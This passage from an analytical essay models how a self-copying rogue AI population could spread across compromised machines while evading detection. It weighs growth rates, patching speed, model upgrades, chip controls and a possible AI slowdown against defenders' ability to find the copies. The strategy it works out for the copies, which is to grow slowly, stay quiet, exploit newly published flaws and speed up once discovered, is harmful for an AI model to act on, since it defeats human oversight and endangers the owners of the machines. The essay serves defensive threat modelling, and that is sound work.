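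A lineage runs little risk of being noticed while it is small. Nearly all the risk comes at the end of its growth, because it accumulates half its copy-days during its last doubling. After 230 days, the quietest lineage in the table has 100 copies, and there is a 99.5% chance that nobody has noticed any of them.

Background turnover limits how much patience can help. Suppose that halving a copy's activity halves its copying and cuts its chance of discovery to a quarter. A lineage that copies very slowly then does most of its copying to replace lost copies, and this copying also risks discovery. The lineage is most likely to reach a given size undiscovered if it copies at twice the turnover rate. With turnover of 1% a day, such a lineage doubles every 69 days. If copies disappeared as slowly as Conficker infections did, it would take about 20 years to reach 10,000 copies, and detection is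 unlikely to stay the same for that long.

### When detection improves

Now let $h$ rise by a fraction $g$ each day. The average number of times people notice a copy becomes

$$\frac{h}{r+g}\left(N^{1+g/r} - 1\right)$$

The following table compares the fast lineage with the one that is ten times slower and a hundred times quieter.

| Improvement per day | Detection doubles every | Fast lineage | Slow lineage |
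|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.007 | 0.61 |
| 0.1% | 23 months | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 0.6% | 4 months | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 10 weeks | 0.0005 | practically zero |

If detection improves by 1% a day, it improves by a factor of 100 over 460 days, so the slow lineage has lost its whole hundredfold advantage in stealth by the end. The fast lineage needs only 46 days, during which detection improves by a factor of 1.6. At 0.1% a day, detection improves by that same factor over the slow lineage's 460 days, and the slow lineage keeps most of its chance of escaping detection. Delay therefore protects people only if $g$ is large enough compared with the lineage's growth rate. In this example, the slow lineage does better than the fast one unless detection doubles in less than about four months.

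Nobody has measured $g$ for rogue AI. A rough substitute is the fall in Mandiant's median dwell time between 2015 and 2023. If the whole fall came from better detection, the daily chance of discovery grew by about 0.09% a day, close to the rate in the second row of the table. Since ransomware gangs account for part of the fall, detection of intruders who stay quiet probably improved more slowly.

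Detection may also improve suddenly. A new scanning method could make a lineage a thousand times easier to find, but its value would depend on whether it arrived before the lineage's last few doublings in size.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

The speed at which people find and repair software flaws is much better documented, and AI has raised it sharply in 2026. VulnCheck, which tracks such flaws, had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the rise to searches that use AI.

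Microsoft used to fix about 100 flaws a month. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 in September and more than 1,400 in October, and that it credits language models for the volume. Microsoft fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total to more than 5,100, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Between May and October, its monthly fixes grew by the equivalent of about 1.7% a day.

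If detection of hidden copies improved that fast, the slow lineage would have no chance. But a patch closes a way into a machine and doesn't reveal a copy already inside, so it lowers $r$ without changing $h$. Halving the growth rate of the quietest lineage would double its growth time to 921 days and cut its chance of staying undetected throughout from 0.61 to 0.37.

Patching also slows the growth of slow lineages the most in relative terms, because their copying rate is closest to their loss rate. In the original example, each quiet copy makes an average of 0.04 new copies a day during the search, and 2% of the quiet copies are lost each day. If patches made half their copying attempts fail, the lineage would stop growing. With the same patches and no search, the noisy lineage would still double every five days.

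The counts overstate progress somewhat. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, whose forecast for the year has already been surpassed, notes that cataloguers have been adding old records. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. That would be good news for defenders if it meant the flaws were running out.

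Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows. The project, which began in April 2026, uses Claude models to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic's public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), gives these figures for open-source software on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
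| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. More than half of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside review. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical and found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained 15 fixes while the total number of findings rose by almost 12,000.

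Both counts are incomplete. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and quietly patch flaws in their own products, and those fixes never appear in the project's public record. The record is therefore a poor measure of all AI-assisted repair, though it illustrates well where the repair process stalls.

The need for human review slows defenders down. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies the company's human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. Sending more unchecked reports moves the work to the volunteers who maintain the software. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws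 Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

AI could write more of the patches too, but Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, found this unreliable. They gave two leading models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, six complicated, high-impact flaws and counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without breaking anything else. Few patches met that standard. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. Newer models may do better, and six hard cases are weak evidence about routine ones.

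### The wait before a patch is installed

A patch protects only those who install it. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days to patch other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data come from February 2026, before the surge in updates. Companies often test updates before installing them, and Krebs on Security reports that the larger batches are straining the teams that do this.

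A delay of 87 days helps a fast lineage much more than a slow one. In that time, the fast lineage in the table could double 25 times, enough to exhaust almost any supply of vulnerable machines. The slow one could double only two and a half times, so it would be less than six times as large when half the machines it depended on had received the patch, which would threaten its survival if it relied on a single flaw.

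A lineage that can read security announcements doesn't have to rely on one flaw, because it can use each announcement to work out where to look next. Attackers already work this way. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future, quoted in Carrier Management (2026), says they take an average of 24 hours to exploit a flaw, down from 72 a year earlier.

In *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, Baines (2026) reports that VulnCheck set up deliberately vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, a free medical-records system, in seven countries. Attackers began exploiting five new flaws within 24 hours after the flaws appeared in the public catalogue. They also installed software with several ways of surviving on the machine, including a backdoor. An intruder who installs such software on the first day may still be there after the owner installs the patch on day 87.

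How much the increase in new flaws helps attackers depends on how many they can use. The share they exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck. If that share held in both years, attackers exploited roughly 1,400 of the flaws catalogued in 2026 and fewer than 700 of those catalogued in 2025. Additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose more slowly, by 37% from a year earlier. But that list is incomplete, since Baines found none of the OpenEMR flaws on it.

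In July a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). That favours defenders for now. Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects AI eventually to make code harder to exploit than ever, but warns of a "critical window of risk" before then (deSouza, 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*). A lineage that spread during that window and then hid could outlast it. Better code would stop the lineage from reaching new machines but wouldn't remove it from machines it already occupied.

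### Whether hidden copies become obsolete

The copies also become outdated. On the trend used in Anthropic's television-box research, a lineage that kept its original small model for 460 days would score about 17 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than new models that run on the same hardware. Meanwhile, defenders would be searching with the newest large models.

Copies can avoid this by downloading a better open-weight model. Poireault cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten. A lineage that upgraded promptly would stay roughly that far behind, however old it was. It would fall further behind if its machines were too weak to run the best open-weight models, as television boxes are. Each upgrade also makes the copy more visible for a while, because it has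 to download several gigabytes and get a new model working.

A small lineage risks little by waiting for a better model. If 100 copies with the quietest lineage's stealth stopped growing for a year, the chance of anyone noticing at least one would be 3.6%. If detection improved by 1% a day from the start of the wait, the chance would be 31%. Meanwhile, other developers would improve the open-weight models, so a population without the computing power to improve itself could still become more capable.

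Falling behind newer models reduces some dangers more than others. To run a large part of the economy, a hidden population would have to compete with companies that had better models and far more chips. But shutting down a power station with a stolen password would require only enough skill to beat that station's defences. If the station never updates its software, a model that is two years out of date may be good enough.

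Chips are harder to upgrade than models, because copies can't download them. Governments could restrict sales and rentals of new chips, and sellers could check their customers' identities. Over several years, this would shrink a hidden population's share of the world's computing power. But the many chips people already own would still work, including the graphics cards in gaming computers. In one online debate about self-copying AI, a participant reported renting three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check. To seriously limit a patient buyer, tighter rules would have to cover small rental firms in many countries.

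### What happens if AI companies slow down

So far, AI companies' progress has left a hidden population behind. If the companies deliberately slowed down, as Dario Amodei and others have urged, the population might catch up. AI safety researchers disagree about how much this matters.

Sceptics think people overrate the threat from self-copying AI. They argue that rogue copies would live on the fringes of society and spend much of their effort avoiding removal. To stay relevant, the copies would have to improve as fast as the leading companies with a tiny fraction of the computing power, and getting rich enough to buy more would make them easier for banks and the police to notice. Meanwhile, companies would be giving millions of other AI agents, some perhaps just as untrustworthy, authorised access to sensitive work. One sceptic compares the rogue copies to North Korea's weapons programme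 during a race between the United States and China to build something worse than nuclear weapons. The programme would be a real problem, but a secondary one, and it would fall further behind every year.

Their opponents reply that this assumes the AI race continues. If governments stopped it because AI had become too dangerous, rogue copies might keep advancing after the companies had stopped. A population scattered over private machines lacks the employees, offices and large chip orders that inspectors can check at a company. One participant guessed that capable rogue AIs would make a serious attempt to slow AI development about 20% less likely to work. Copies that were good at hacking could also steal the companies' newest models instead of developing their own.

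The sceptics answer that a world able to pause AI development could also restrict rogue AI. This is convincing for a population that needs data centres, because the same chip controls would restrict both. It is less convincing for one that runs on household devices such as television boxes, because a government with the political will to close a company's training programme in a day can't find those copies by will alone.

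The effect of a slowdown depends largely on whether it covers open-weight models. If the leading companies stopped improving their models while open-weight developers continued at their current pace, the gap of four to seven months would close in about that time. Hidden copies with good enough hardware could then run models as capable as the defenders'. If the open-weight developers stopped too, the copies would have to improve through their own work. Better notes could help them, as they helped the small model in Anthropic's experiment, but training a better model on television boxes would be very hard.

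A slowdown would also give defenders time to use the tools they already have. More than 31,000 of the candidate flaws on Anthropic's dashboard still await outside review, and people could review them without any new model. If everyone's AI stopped improving, delay would help whichever side had more work left that it could finish with existing tools. For now that is probably the defenders, at least on machines that somebody maintains.

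### Defences that need an alarm

Some defences improve even if nobody suspects that a rogue population exists. People patch software and replace old machines to protect against ordinary criminals, and banks check identities to prevent fraud. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox web browser in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla, which makes the browser, had reason to fix those flaws without any warning about escaped AI.

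Other defences depend on somebody raising an alarm. Few internet providers would look for language models on their customers' televisions without a reason, and nobody can write a scan for a particular lineage before catching one of its copies. International searches need even more justification. In the debate over self-copying AI, one participant was only about 60% confident that humanity would respond cautiously to autonomous AI. Their reasons for doubt included the lack of laws against it, the need for dozens of countries to cooperate, and the likelihood that people would dismiss the danger while the copies did no obvious harm.

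The argument that slow growth gives people time to prepare therefore applies only to defences that need no alarm, unless a warning comes from another source, such as another lineage or a published experiment. The model shows how much the date of such a warning matters. Suppose detection improves by 0.1% a day until an outside alarm, and by 1% a day afterwards.

| Alarm | Size of the slow lineage at the alarm | Its chance of reaching 10,000 unseen |
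|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.47 |
| Day 400 | 3,000 | 0.38 |
| Day 300 | 400 | 0.11 |
| Day 200 | 55 | 0.004 |

An alarm on day 200 nearly eliminates the lineage's chance of staying hidden, but one on day 400 changes little because it leaves only two months for the better detection to build up.

Without an outside warning, defenders learn of a lineage only when someone notices one of its copies, and stealth delays that. With a constant detection rate, the median lineage size when people first notice a copy is $0.69r/h$, or about 1,400 copies for the fast lineage and 14,000 for the quietest one.

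After the first discovery, slowness starts to help the defenders. Suppose they need 60 days to build and distribute a working scan. In that time the slow lineage would grow from 14,000 copies to about 46,000, while the fast one would pass 200 million if it didn't run out of machines first. The defenders keep this advantage only if the lineage stays slow, and a patient agent that learned of the discovery could speed up at once.
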